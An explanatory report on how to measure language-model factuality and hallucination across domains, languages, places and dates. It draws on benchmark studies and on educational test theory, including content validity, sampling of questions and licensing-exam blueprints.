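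In *Self-Memory Alignment*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that different models tended to have the same strong and weak domains. They tested 14 models on FactualBench, a set of 3,462 short questions in Chinese that they had built from popular entries in an online encyclopedia. The questions covered 20 domains, from medicine to internet slang. Overall accuracy ranged from 39% for Llama-3-8B to 76% for DeepSeek-V2, but no domain was among one model's five best and another model's five worst.

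Across 14 models, none of the 20 domains was among the best for one model and among the worst for another. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because if each model's best and worst domains were random, any given domain would have only about a 4% chance of avoiding such a clash. The result is somewhat less impressive because several of the models are related, having come from the same developers.

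Zhang and colleagues suggest that domains require different types of knowledge and that training data cover them unevenly. More material on a subject doesn't seem to ensure high accuracy. Film and entertainment supplied 30% of the questions the researchers generated, more than any other domain, but had the lowest average accuracy.

An evaluator can use shared difficulty to predict error rates. If a dozen models have all done worse on film than on medicine, a new model will probably do so too. But the FactualBench result doesn't show that the best model in medicine will be the best in film, so it neither supports nor contradicts the correlations from HALLUHARD and HALOGEN.

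### Web search, reasoning and longer conversations

Developers often test a change in one field and hope it will help in others. HALLUHARD includes several such changes. The table shows the effect of each one on the hallucination rate, in percentage points.

| Change | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search for Claude Opus 4.5 | −11.8 | −54.4 | −56.4 | +3.3 |
| Web search for GPT-5.2 with reasoning | +2.1 | −22.7 | −25.2 | −16.4 |
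| Reasoning for GPT-5.2 | −12.9 | −4.1 | +1.3 | −4.6 |
| Reasoning for GPT-5 | −5.9 | −3.8 | −9.0 | −9.1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner instead of DeepSeek-Chat | −0.7 | −1.5 | −0.9 | +6.8 |
| GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-nano | −24.5 | −5.8 | −2.5 | −20.7 |

Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate in research from 84.0% to 29.6%, but its rate in coding went from 25.7% to 29.0%. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the rate in law went from 33.5% to 35.6%, while the rates in the other three fields fell. Both increases are within the margin of error, so they don't show that search did harm. But a large benefit in research doesn't guarantee a similar benefit in other fields, and the field without a benefit can differ from one model to another.

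Search also reversed the order of these two models in every field. Without it, GPT-5.2 had the lower rate in law, research and medicine, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lower rate in coding. So a ranking that carries over between fields may not hold after a change to the models.

Fan and colleagues offer some reasons for the uneven effect. In research, search reduced faulty references from 38.6% of claims to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Ensuring that sources supported the claims was harder. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. GPT-5.2 tended to cite research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, which probably explains why Claude had far fewer unsupported claims. Citing more accessible sources would help little in coding, where the judge checks for invented functions and packages.

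The effect of reasoning also varied by field and model. Turning it on helped GPT-5.2 most in law and GPT-5 most in medicine and coding, while DeepSeek's reasoning model did worse in coding than its non-reasoning model.

Percentage points can make an effect look more uneven across fields than it is, because models have less room to differ in a field where nearly every claim fails. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 24.5 points lower than GPT-5-nano's in law but only 5.8 points lower in research. In law, GPT-5-nano made 3.4 hallucinated claims for every sound one, and GPT-5 made 1.1. In research, the figures were 31 and 10, so the improvement was about threefold in both fields. An evaluator comparing the effect of a change across fields should look at these ratios as well as the differences in points. The effect of web search is uneven even when measured by ratios, since it left Claude's coding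 results no better by either measure.

A longer conversation can have opposite effects in different fields. Over the three responses of a conversation, hallucination rates rose in the fields that required citations but fell in coding. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in a first response appeared again later, which suggests that models build on their own mistakes. Programming conversations tended to narrow from building something to fixing one function, which gave the models fewer chances to make things up.

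### Training on one subject and testing on another

Training a model to be more factual seems to carry over only partly between subjects. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes an experiment with three subjects: biographies, plots of books and films, and medical terms. The researchers had a model write ten texts about each person, plot or term in the training set. They split the texts into claims and used a simple classifier of the model's internal activity to remove claims the model seemed to represent as false. They then trained the model on what was left and tested it on new names, titles and terms.

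The table shows the share of claims that were correct for Mistral-7B, a small open model, before and after training on each subject.

| Tested on | No extra training | Trained on biographies | Trained on plots | Trained on medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 29.6% | 76.6% | 68.6% | 56.8% |
| Plots | 13.6% | 59.7% | 70.9% | 54.1% |
| Medical terms | 34.6% | 53.6% | 52.0% | 68.8% |

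Training on any one of the three subjects improved results on all three, but training on the subject being tested always worked best. For example, training on biographies improved results on medical terms by 19.0 points, compared with 34.2 points from training on medical terms. Across the six combinations in which the training and test subjects differed, the improvement was between 51% and 83% of that from training on the test subject.

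The results for Llama-2 7B, another small model, were less consistent. Training on medical terms left its accuracy on plots about the same, at 46.4% compared with 47.4% before. When the researchers used Wikipedia instead of the classifier to decide which claims to remove, its accuracy on plots fell to 38.2%.

Part of what carried over may have been a tendency to say less. Before training, Mistral's biographies contained an average of 63 claims. After training on plots, they contained about 14, and the model declined to write 44.5% of the biographies. Multiplying the averages suggests that a biography went from about 19 correct claims to nine. The share of correct claims rose because the number of false claims fell even more.

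The researchers tested whether shorter answers alone could explain the improvement by removing claims from the training texts at random. Training on these shortened texts raised accuracy on biographies from 29.6% to 53.4%, about half of the full improvement from training on biographies. For medical terms, it produced only about a fifth of the full improvement. The researchers report this comparison only within the same subject, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement from one subject to another came from shorter answers. All three sets of reference texts also came from Wikipedia, so the training may have carried over more easily than it would from biographies to case law, for example.

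Improvements can carry over less easily between types of test. Zhang and colleagues applied three existing methods of factuality training to Qwen2-7B, a small Chinese model. One of them, FLAME, raised the model's score on HalluQA, a Chinese test of misleading questions, from 46.4% to 50.0%. But it lowered the score on TruthfulQA from 52.8% to 50.4% and on FactualBench from 56.3% to 55.2%.

Their own method did better. They had the model answer each FactualBench training question eight times, checked the answers against a reference, and trained the model to prefer its correct answers to its incorrect ones. This improved Qwen2 on every test they used. Baichuan1, another Chinese model, improved by 9.1 points on FactualBench, 3.6 on TruthfulQA and 0.3 on HaluEval, where the model has to recognize hallucinations instead of answering questions. A developer who looked only at FactualBench and assumed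 the other two tests would improve as much would have greatly overestimated their gains.

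## How does test theory define the body of knowledge to be sampled?

A model's score in one field is weak evidence about its accuracy in another, so anyone who wants to measure its accuracy on a body of knowledge has to draw questions from it. Schools and licensing boards faced this problem long before AI companies did, because a chemistry teacher can't ask about everything in the course and a nursing board can't watch every candidate treat every kind of patient. Specialists in educational and psychological testing have therefore developed ways to define what a test should cover before anyone writes a question.

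### Content validity

Test specialists call a test content valid if its items represent the content it claims to cover. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure as defining the content first and then selecting items from it systematically. One of the paper's examples is the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire that measures how depressed someone is. A 1982 study compared it with the nine official criteria for depression. The questionnaire covered six criteria well, covered changes in sleep and eating only partly, and left out agitation.

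The researcher could spot the missing symptom only because someone had written down the nine criteria. An evaluator who wants to measure accuracy in tax law needs a similar list. Without one, the evaluator could easily write 200 good questions about income tax and VAT and never notice that none covers inheritance tax.

*The Meaning of Content Validity* (Fitzpatrick, 1983) reviews how specialists use the term "content validity". Specialists typically ask experts whether each item fits the content it was written for, and whether the items together represent that content. A test can meet one standard without meeting the other. If 190 of the 200 tax questions concern income tax, every question belongs in the test, but the set is a poor sample of tax law.

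Fitzpatrick nevertheless argues for dropping the term "content validity," because validity concerns what a score means, and experts who look only at the questions learn nothing about anyone's scores. Fitzpatrick suggests "content representativeness" for how well the items match the defined content, and "content relevance" for how well the defined content matches what the user cares about. Specialists kept the old term, but the distinction is useful. For example, a designer could define law as the published decisions of US appeals courts and draw questions that represent them very well, but those questions would be almost irrelevant to a tenant in Lyon.

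### Rules that generate every question

Experts can disagree about whether a set of questions represents a field. In the 1960s, some test designers tried to avoid this disagreement by writing rules that generate every admissible question. *A "Universe-Defined" System of Arithmetic Achievement Tests* (Hively, Patterson and Page, 1968) applied this idea to school arithmetic.

The basic unit is the "item form", which Hively developed in 1963, according to a research report from the American testing organization ACT. An item form is a sentence with fixed wording and one or more blanks, plus a list of what can go in each blank. ACT's example is an equation to solve for *x*, with three blanks that each take a whole number from 2 to 20. There are 19 such numbers, so the form defines a universe of 19³ = 6,859 questions.

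A random sample from a universe like this gives an unbiased estimate of the score on the whole universe, as H. G. Osburn wrote in 1968 (quoted in a bibliography by Caveon, a test-security company). "Unbiased" means that scores on many such samples would average out to the score on all 6,859 questions, although any one sample can be too high or too low by chance. Each test can be a small fraction of the universe. Montague, in *Use of Matrix Sampling Procedures*, used 32-question tests to represent a universe of 640 problems.

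A factuality evaluator could use the form "What was the standard rate of VAT in [country] on 1 January [year]?" Filling it in for the 27 members of the European Union and ten years gives 270 questions. If a model gets 12 of 60 questions wrong, the best estimate is that it would get 54 of the 270 wrong. Because the 60 were chosen at random, the evaluator doesn't have to argue separately that they represent the 270.

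The universe is very narrow, though. None of the 270 questions covers which goods are exempt from VAT or which businesses have to register. A designer can add more forms, but many questions about tax don't fit a template. KGHaluBench's templates have the same limitation.

A full definition covers more than the wording of the questions. Fitzpatrick recommends a scheme by the testing specialist W. James Popham, which has four parts:

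- rules for the content and structure of the items
- rules for scoring the responses
- the instructions that the test taker receives
- at least one sample item.

Scoring rules belong in the definition because they can change the result, as the range later added to SimpleQA's question about UN Volunteers did.

Fitzpatrick also says a definition should be clear enough that, if two designers each built a test from it, the same people's scores on the two tests would differ only by chance. The label "law" is far too vague for this, because one designer could follow it by writing 150 questions about famous constitutional cases and another by writing 150 about local planning rules.

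### Deciding how far a score should generalize

A test score also depends on conditions other than the choice of questions. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory to account for these conditions. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, explains it using a test of writing ability, where a student's mark depends on the essay topic and the marker as well as on how well the student writes.

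The tester first decides which topics and markers would be acceptable, a set Brennan calls the universe of admissible observations. A trial with several topics and markers then measures how much each affects the marks. Finally, the decision maker chooses the universe of generalization, the range of conditions over which the conclusion should hold.

In a factuality evaluation, the conditions might be the facts, the wordings of the questions and the judges. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 200 questions about German employment law and has one judging model grade the answers. If the conclusion is only about what that judge would accept, it doesn't matter how another judge would have graded the answers. But if the conclusion is about how often the model misstates the law, the result has to hold for any competent judge, and a test with one judge can't show how much judges differ. The score is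 the same either way, but the broader conclusion is much less certain.

Cronbach and co-authors recognized two objections to treating test items as a random sample, according to Caveon's summary of their 1963 paper. Testers usually define the universe of items vaguely, and they never sample from it strictly at random. Both objections apply to most of today's factuality benchmarks.

In 1982, Michael Kane used the same ideas to build a sampling model of validity. The quantity of interest in this model is the average over every observation in the universe. A measurement is valid to the extent that it comes close to this average, and reliable to the extent that repeated measurements agree. Standardizing a test can therefore make it more reliable but less valid.

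For example, suppose the universe consists of questions about medicines, half of them in textbook language and half in the words a patient would use. A model gets 90% of the textbook versions right and 60% of the patients' versions, so its average over the universe is 75%. A test that uses only textbook language will consistently give a score of about 90%, which is 15 points too high. A test with randomly chosen wording will give more variable scores, but they will centre on 75%.

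Benchmark designers usually hold the wording and format constant so that every model is given the same test. That is reasonable for comparing models, but it can bias the estimate of how often each model is wrong.

### Missing content and irrelevant skills

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, the psychologist Samuel Messick (1995) describes two general ways a test can fail. He calls the quality that a test should measure the "construct." A test suffers from "construct underrepresentation" if it leaves out important parts of the construct, and from "construct-irrelevant variance" if its scores also depend on something else. The same test can have both faults.

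A health test that covers drugs and diagnoses but not first aid underrepresents health knowledge. A model could give dangerous advice about choking and still get an excellent score.

Skills that a test isn't meant to measure can make it too hard or too easy. In Messick's example of unfair difficulty, hard-to-read questions on a test of subject knowledge give poor readers scores that are too low. The AA-Omniscience question about coal coke could have a similar effect. A model might know the fuel's heating value in megajoules per kilogram but make a mistake converting it to million British thermal units per short ton, and the grader would record this arithmetic mistake as a factual error.

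Strict output formats can also make a test unfairly hard. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 21.1% required a specific format, such as JSON, a way of laying out data for computers.

Messick's example of unfair easiness is a reading test with a passage that some people already know well. A model that has memorized leaked questions has the same advantage. So does a model that tends to say "yes" when every right answer is "yes", as with HALOGEN's questions about prime numbers.

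Whether a skill is irrelevant depends on what the test is for. Messick points out that the ability to communicate mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American teaching standards describe. Similarly, a model's willingness to guess is a distraction for an evaluator who wants to know which facts the model can recall, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to know how often the model misinforms people.

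Some critics think this approach skips a necessary first step. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that Messick and Kane offer little help in working out what a construct is. Freiesleben wants researchers to map how a capability such as reasoning relates to others, such as memory, before writing a test.

That seems sensible for reasoning, which people define in many ways. A factuality evaluation can mostly avoid the problem by claiming only what an evaluator can observe, which is the share of a defined set of questions that a model answers correctly. Freiesleben notes that Kane considered such maps necessary mainly for theoretical constructs. An evaluator who also claims that the model "understands medicine" needs a theory of what that means.

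### How a licensing exam gets its content

Licensing boards have to defend their exams to people who fail them, so they need a good reason for including each topic. According to Fitzpatrick's review, the standard advice is to base an employment test on an analysis of the job or on the judgement of people who know it well.

The NCLEX-RN, the exam for registered nurses in the United States and most of Canada, is a useful example because its owner, the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, publishes the details. The process has four main steps:

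1. The council surveys newly licensed nurses about a long list of tasks. It asks how often they do each one and how important it is.
2. A panel of nursing experts reviews the results.
3. The council publishes a test plan, which sets the share of the exam for each area of content. Test specialists call a plan of this kind a blueprint.
4. Nurses write questions to fit the plan and other nurses review them. The council then tries the questions out on candidates before counting them towards anyone's result.

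These were the shares in the plan that applied from April 2023 to March 2026:

| Area of content | Share of the exam |
|---|---|
| Management of care | 15–21% |
| Drugs and intravenous treatments | 13–19% |
| Physiological adaptation (care during illness) | 11–17% |
| Safety and infection control | 10–16% |
| Reduction of risk | 9–15% |
| Health promotion and maintenance | 6–12% |
| Psychosocial integrity (mental and social wellbeing) | 6–12% |
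| Basic care and comfort | 6–12% |

The plan divides the content by what patients need, whereas a group of academics might have started with anatomy, physiology and pharmacology. Its largest area includes deciding which patient to see first and which tasks to delegate. Asking about importance as well as frequency keeps rare emergencies in the exam. A nurse may almost never have to deal with a severe allergic reaction to a drug, but a mistake could be fatal.

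The council sets each area's share before anyone writes a question, so if an area has too few good questions, the writers have to produce more. SimpleQA Verified instead balanced the topics of questions that already existed.

Evaluators often borrow the questions from professional exams but not the method behind them. Alaa and colleagues found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models tested them on benchmarks made from medical exams. These exams are designed for people. A medical board can assume that someone who answers a few hundred questions correctly can also do many things the exam doesn't ask about, partly because researchers have compared doctors' exam scores with their later performance.

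Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume the same is true of a language model. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) call this a problem of construct equivalence, meaning whether a quality is the same thing in a model as in a person.

An evaluator who copied the method would also need to survey different people. The nursing survey shows what new nurses do at work, which differs from what nurses or patients ask a chatbot.

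### From a test score to real use

Someone who uses a published score to decide whether to trust a model relies on a chain of three inferences.

| Inference | What has to be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| From the answers to a test score | The references and the judge are right | The judge rejects a real article because of a wrong page number |
| From the test score to the whole domain | The questions represent the domain | The designer used only questions that Wikipedia can answer |
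| From the domain to real use | The domain matches what people ask | The domain is appeals court decisions, but people ask about leases |

When designers use whatever questions are easiest to get, they have a convenience sample, and its score doesn't support conclusions about the whole domain. Suppose a domain consists of 1,000 questions about renting a home. Wikipedia has the answers to 300 of them. A model gets 10% of those 300 wrong and 40% of the other 700, so its error rate for the whole domain is 31%. An evaluator who takes questions only from Wikipedia will measure an error rate of around 10%. A larger sample from Wikipedia would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be about 21 points too low.

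The evaluator could make the inference valid by redefining the domain as "questions about renting that Wikipedia can answer". The score would then be a fair estimate for that domain, but the next step would fail instead, because tenants also ask other questions.

Convenience samples are common. Bean and colleagues narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading AI conferences down to 445 that introduced a benchmark. A team of 29 experts recorded how the designers had chosen their items. Many benchmarks used more than one method.

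| Method | How items get into the benchmark | Used at least partly | Used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | The designer defines the possible tasks and picks from them deliberately | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | The designer keeps every item that meets set rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience | The designer uses data that is easy to get | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random | The designer defines the possible tasks and picks from them at random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

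(The 39.3% adds the 12.3% that used only convenience sampling to another 27.0% that used it in part. Elsewhere in the paper, Bean and colleagues give 27.0% as the total.)

These percentages are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately on how to classify the same papers. They also cover benchmarks of all kinds, from coding to moral reasoning, so factuality benchmarks could be better or worse than average. Still, fewer than one in five benchmarks used any random sampling, the only method in the table that would justify an ordinary margin of error for the whole domain.

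Reusing old material is one way a benchmark ends up with a convenience sample. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks took at least some items from earlier ones, and 7.7% took all their items from a single earlier benchmark. They give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's results on it wouldn't predict how the model does with larger numbers. Pub quiz questions would have a similar flaw in a factuality test, since quiz writers prefer facts that somebody in the room might know.

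Targeted sampling can be better than random sampling for some purposes, such as finding dangerous errors, because the evaluator can look where they are likely to be. But the resulting error rate describes only the chosen questions, unless the evaluator also knows how common such questions are in the domain.

### Accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy beyond it

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made a similar distinction in its February 2026 report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026). The report separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

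Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have the same estimate but different uncertainty. If a hypothetical model gets 160 out of 200 questions right and gives the same answers every time, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no margin of error, because its results on those 200 questions are fully known. Its generalized accuracy is also about 80%, but with a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, because another 200 questions could have been easier or harder. The nearly identical scores from ten runs of AA-Omniscience were therefore evidence only about benchmark accuracy.

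Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report* (2026), some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer comparing such a pair would know which model did better on those questions, but might not know which would do better on other questions of the same kind.

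The two kinds of accuracy can also be uncertain for different reasons. The models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables of data and one with questions about whether an argument was logically valid. On the table problems, a model tended to get the same result each time it tried a question, and results varied more between questions. On the logic problems, results varied more between attempts at the same question. Running the test again would therefore reveal more of the uncertainty in the logic score, while new questions would reveal more of it in the table score.

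Keller and colleagues recommend statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. With some extra assumptions, this approach gives a narrower margin of error for generalized accuracy. The approach also showed that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 AI models.

The chemistry result shows a limit of generalized accuracy. If the designers had included more chemistry, the scores would have been lower, and so would the estimates for "similar" questions. A margin of error accounts for chance in which questions were selected, but not for a designer who included too little chemistry or took every question from Wikipedia. Someone still has to define the wider population of questions. NIST's separate draft guidance on running benchmarks, introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*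 (2026), has three sections, the first of which covers defining the evaluation's objective and selecting benchmarks to match.

### Populations that can be listed

One could object that none of this helps with a general factuality test, because nobody has a list of all knowledge. Random sampling requires a list, or at least a rule that generates one, and people create new facts every day. Even a database as large as Wikidata has big gaps. Chatterji, in a textbook chapter on designing assessments, advises that a universe should ideally rest on an accepted body of knowledge with "a discernible boundary", which the set of all true facts lacks.

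The objection is correct, and it means that no benchmark can support a claim about how factual a model is in general. But few people need such a claim. A hospital wants to know how factual a model is about the conditions its doctors treat, and a tax office wants to know the same about one country's tax code. These populations of facts are much easier to list.

Medicine has unusually good lists of its concepts. Alaa and colleagues point to ICD, the international classification of diseases, and SNOMED, a detailed vocabulary of clinical terms. They suggest using patients' records to see how common each concept is in a particular population. A hospital could then check whether a benchmark covers its own patients' conditions in reasonable proportions. But records don't show what people ask a chatbot, since someone with a mild cold may ask for advice without ever seeing a doctor.

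A list of topics doesn't specify which questions to ask about each one. Type 2 diabetes, for example, has its own ICD code, but one could ask endless questions about it. A designer can choose conditions at random and then write some of the questions from item forms, such as "What is the usual first treatment for [condition]?" For the rest, the designer has to rely on experts' judgement about what is worth asking.

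*A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Next Generation Science Standards, which set out what American students should learn in science. It covers 12 areas at each level of schooling. In each area, the researchers aimed for about 100 questions, divided almost equally between recalling facts, understanding concepts and applying knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions. Three other models checked whether the answers were right and whether the questions matched the standards, and the researchers kept only the questions that all three approved.

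Even with a good list, some questions didn't match the standards properly. A person found these when reviewing the finished set, although the three models had approved them.

The checks also changed the balance of question types. The target for middle school was 34 recall questions in each of the 12 areas, or 408 in total, but only 329 made it into the final set, a shortfall of 19%, compared with 5% for conceptual questions and 6% for applied ones. In the area with the fewest recall questions, 22 remained, alongside 30 conceptual and 32 applied. Readers can see this change because Schroeder and colleagues published the counts of each question type for every area, not only the area totals.

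## What must a test vary besides subject?

A test can cover every subject and still miss most of a model's errors if its questions are all in English, concern the United States, have answers that were public for years and contain no false assumptions. A tenant in Lyon might ask in French about a rule that changed last month, and misstate it in the question. To cover that case, a designer has to vary language, place, date and the form of the question as well as subject.

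### Separate effects and interactions

Language has a separate effect if changing it adds the same amount to the error rate in every subject. It interacts with subject if the amount differs. This invented example shows both possibilities:

| | English | Portuguese, separate effects | Portuguese, interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 20% | 30% | 38% |
| Health | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| Average | 15% | 25% | 25% |

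Switching from English to Portuguese adds ten points on average in both cases. If the effects of language and subject are separate, an evaluator can test law in both languages and health only in English, then add ten points to predict the rate for health in Portuguese. If the effects interact, the switch adds 18 points in law but only 2 in health, so the same method predicts 28% for health in Portuguese when the true rate is 12%.

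A pattern like this is plausible because a drug works the same way in Brazil as in Britain, while the rules on leases differ. But if the Portuguese law questions are about Brazilian law, the cause could be the country rather than the language. The choice between points and ratios also matters, because in the "separate effects" column errors double in health but rise by only half in law.

### Language

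The most direct way to measure the effect of language is to ask the same questions in more than one. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on events in 22 countries. It asked every question in English and, for the 16 countries where English isn't the main language, again in a local language. For ten of those countries, average accuracy changed by less than three points. It fell sharply in Amharic, used for Ethiopia, and Tok Pisin, used for Papua New Guinea. Qwen2-72B had the biggest overall drop outside English, largely because it declined to answer more questions, so lower accuracy in another language doesn't always mean more false statements.

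Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) report much larger differences in *FactNet*. They took 2,000 facts from Wikidata and divided them into three tiers by language, from major languages such as English and Chinese to those with the fewest resources. The table shows wrong answers as a share of the questions each model didn't refuse.

| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.4% | 35.7% | 44.1% |
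| Qwen-2.5-72B | 27.8% | 39.2% | 48.3% |

It isn't clear that the language of the question caused this. Shen and colleagues built the questions from English labels, so the tiers may instead describe the languages in which people have documented each fact. If so, models did worse because the facts were less familiar, and translating an English test into a Tier 3 language wouldn't reproduce the result.

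The effect of language can also depend on the type of question. *BHRAM-IL* (Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models on matching questions in English, Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi and Odia. Some questions contained a mistake that the model had to notice. One asks who the prime minister of Gujarat is, although Gujarat is an Indian state and has a chief minister. On these questions, the average score was 0.57 in English and about 0.38 in the Indian languages.

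In mathematics, the average score was about 0.23 in every language. Three models scored around 0.8, so the other 11 must have averaged less than 0.1, which left them little room to score lower in Hindi. The apparent interaction between subject and language may therefore only reflect these low scores.

A subject's score can also depend on how the scoring rule treats answers in the wrong language. Terdalkar and colleagues found that models answered technology questions in the wrong language 46% of the time, more often than in any of the other 18 general subjects. Technology had a middling score of 0.09 under strict scoring, but the highest score of any subject, 0.51, under a lenient rule that accepted the wrong language and small differences in wording.

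A test in a single language can't measure the effect of language. Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, asked 17 models 827 questions in Arabic, and factual hallucination rates ranged from 25% for GPT-5 to 85% for Noon, a small Arabic model. They didn't ask the same questions in English. They had also discarded questions that two or fewer models got wrong, which partly explains the high rates.

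Comparisons within the Arabic test are more informative. Sixteen of the 17 models did worse on questions about Arab culture than on the test as a whole. A designer who merely translated an English benchmark would probably have included few such questions.

### Place

Jackson and colleagues rely on American and British sources. This is a bigger problem in law than in chemistry, because a compound has the same boiling point in every country.

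Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, measured the effect of place by keeping the legal problem the same. They rewrote 100 requests for legal advice from Reddit to remove any sign of where they came from, then set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. One was about how long a landlord can keep a former tenant's deposit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each had to answer, cite a law and summarize it, and two lawyers compared the summaries with the actual laws. Each cell in the table shows the share of 75 responses that contained a hallucination.

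| Problem | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 54.7% | 61.3% | 78.7% |
| Crime and traffic | 41.3% | 54.7% | 68.0% |
| Family | 42.7% | 54.7% | 56.0% |
| Employment | 42.7% | 48.0% | 41.3% |
| All problems | 45% | 55% | 61% |

These rates include minor faults, such as citing the wrong subsection for a correct deadline. The rates for major hallucinations alone were 24% in Los Angeles, 37% in London and 46% in Sydney, so the order was the same.

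Even within law, the effect of place seems to depend on the subject. Moving a housing problem from Los Angeles to Sydney raised the hallucination rate by 24 percentage points, while moving an employment problem made almost no difference. Among the Sydney responses, 39% of those that cited the Fair Work Act, which applies across Australia, contained a hallucination, compared with all 32 of those that cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in New South Wales. Curran and colleagues suggest that models may have seen more text about laws that cover more people.

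The size of this interaction is uncertain. The effect of the move differed by about 25 points between housing and employment, with a margin of error of around 21 points either way if the responses are treated as independent. The true difference is probably smaller, because this was the second-largest gap between any two of the four kinds of problem, and picking out a large gap tends to overstate it.

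Many studies that compare places use different questions for each region, which makes the results harder to interpret. In Almeida and colleagues' test, average accuracy was at least 20 points lower for 12 of the 22 countries than for the United States. Average accuracy correlated strongly with a country's GDP (rank correlation 0.73) but hardly at all with its population (0.15). *ListQA* (2026), which tests questions whose answers are lists, also finds the lowest scores on African and Asian content. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) reports that models checked claims from the Global North more accurately than claims from the Global South.

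But two small models in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) show the opposite pattern. Velvet-14B got 66% of questions about Africa right and 59% of those about Europe, and Apertus-8B got 68% and 59%. The test has 341 questions about Africa and 4,288 about Europe. Its questions about Africa may cover better-known facts than its questions about Europe, while those in the other studies may cover more obscure ones. Unless questions are matched for how well known their facts are, a difference in scores between places could be due to rarity.

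Questions matched across countries can miss local knowledge, because people in different countries need to know different things. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model, argues that translated English benchmarks miss these differences, particularly in history, geography and culture. The model's developers therefore wrote their own Russian tests. A designer may need matched questions to compare places and local questions to cover what people in each place ask.

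Alansari and Luqman left law out of their test because laws differ so much between Arab countries. They could have kept it by naming the country in each question, as Curran and colleagues did.

### Date

Questions about events after a model's training ended are a problem because the model has never read about them. So are questions about facts that have since changed, such as a tax rate, because the model may have learned an answer that used to be right.

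Almeida and colleagues tested the first kind in April 2025, using events from 2015 to 2025. Accuracy was fairly stable for events up to 2022 and fell for later ones, which most models also refused to answer about more often. GPT-4.1 led GPT-4o by 14 points overall but by only two on events before 2023. Most of its advantage therefore came from more recent training data, and a buyer interested in earlier events would have gained little by switching.

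The mix of dates can also distort a comparison between places. In this test, 81% of the questions about Germany are about events from 2023 or later, compared with 15% of those about Mexico. A model trained on data up to 2022 could know both countries' earlier history equally well and still score far lower on Germany. Almeida and colleagues therefore also published results for the earlier events alone.

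Recent facts, like rare ones, can distort a comparison between subjects. If 30% of the software questions in a test rely on facts newer than a model's training data, but only 2% of the history questions do, the model will look worse at software.

Facts that have changed are harder to include, and many test designers, including SimpleQA's, avoid them. Almeida and colleagues told their question-writing model to leave them out, so their results don't measure how often a model gives an outdated answer. Outdated answers could be more dangerous than ignorance of new events, because a model may decline to answer a question about an event missing from its training data but give an old tax rate without a caveat if that rate appeared there many times.

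Putting a date in the question keeps the reference answer valid, as when Alansari and Luqman asked for Qatar's VAT rate in 2025. But a dated question doesn't test how a model answers when someone asks for the rate without giving a year. A test of current knowledge therefore also needs some undated questions, with reference answers that someone updates before each run.

A designer can also label each question with a date. Jackson and colleagues estimated the month in which the answer to each question first became public. They consider it fair for models with older training data to lose points on recent questions, because they want to reward up-to-date knowledge. That makes sense for choosing a model, but someone comparing subjects should use only questions whose answers every model could have learned.

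### Form of the question

Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's error rate on English facts depended heavily on the type of fact.

| Type of fact | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Dates and periods | 34.2% |
| Relations between people or organizations | 31.7% |
| Quantities | 16.5% |
| Locations | 12.8% |

Questions in any subject can ask for different types of fact, such as a composer's date or place of birth. But subjects can look different because their tests contain different mixes of these types. Suppose a history test has 60% dates, 20% relations, 10% quantities and 10% locations, while a geography test has 10% dates, 10% relations, 30% quantities and 50% locations. If GPT-4o had the error rates in the table in both subjects, it would get about 30% wrong in history and 18% in geography. The 12-point gap would come entirely from the mix of fact types.

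Even these types are broad. Models look fairly reliable on quantities in this table, but every model that Rahman and colleagues tested got all the census figures wrong, probably because few web pages contain them. A designer should not assume that one set of numerical questions represents all others.

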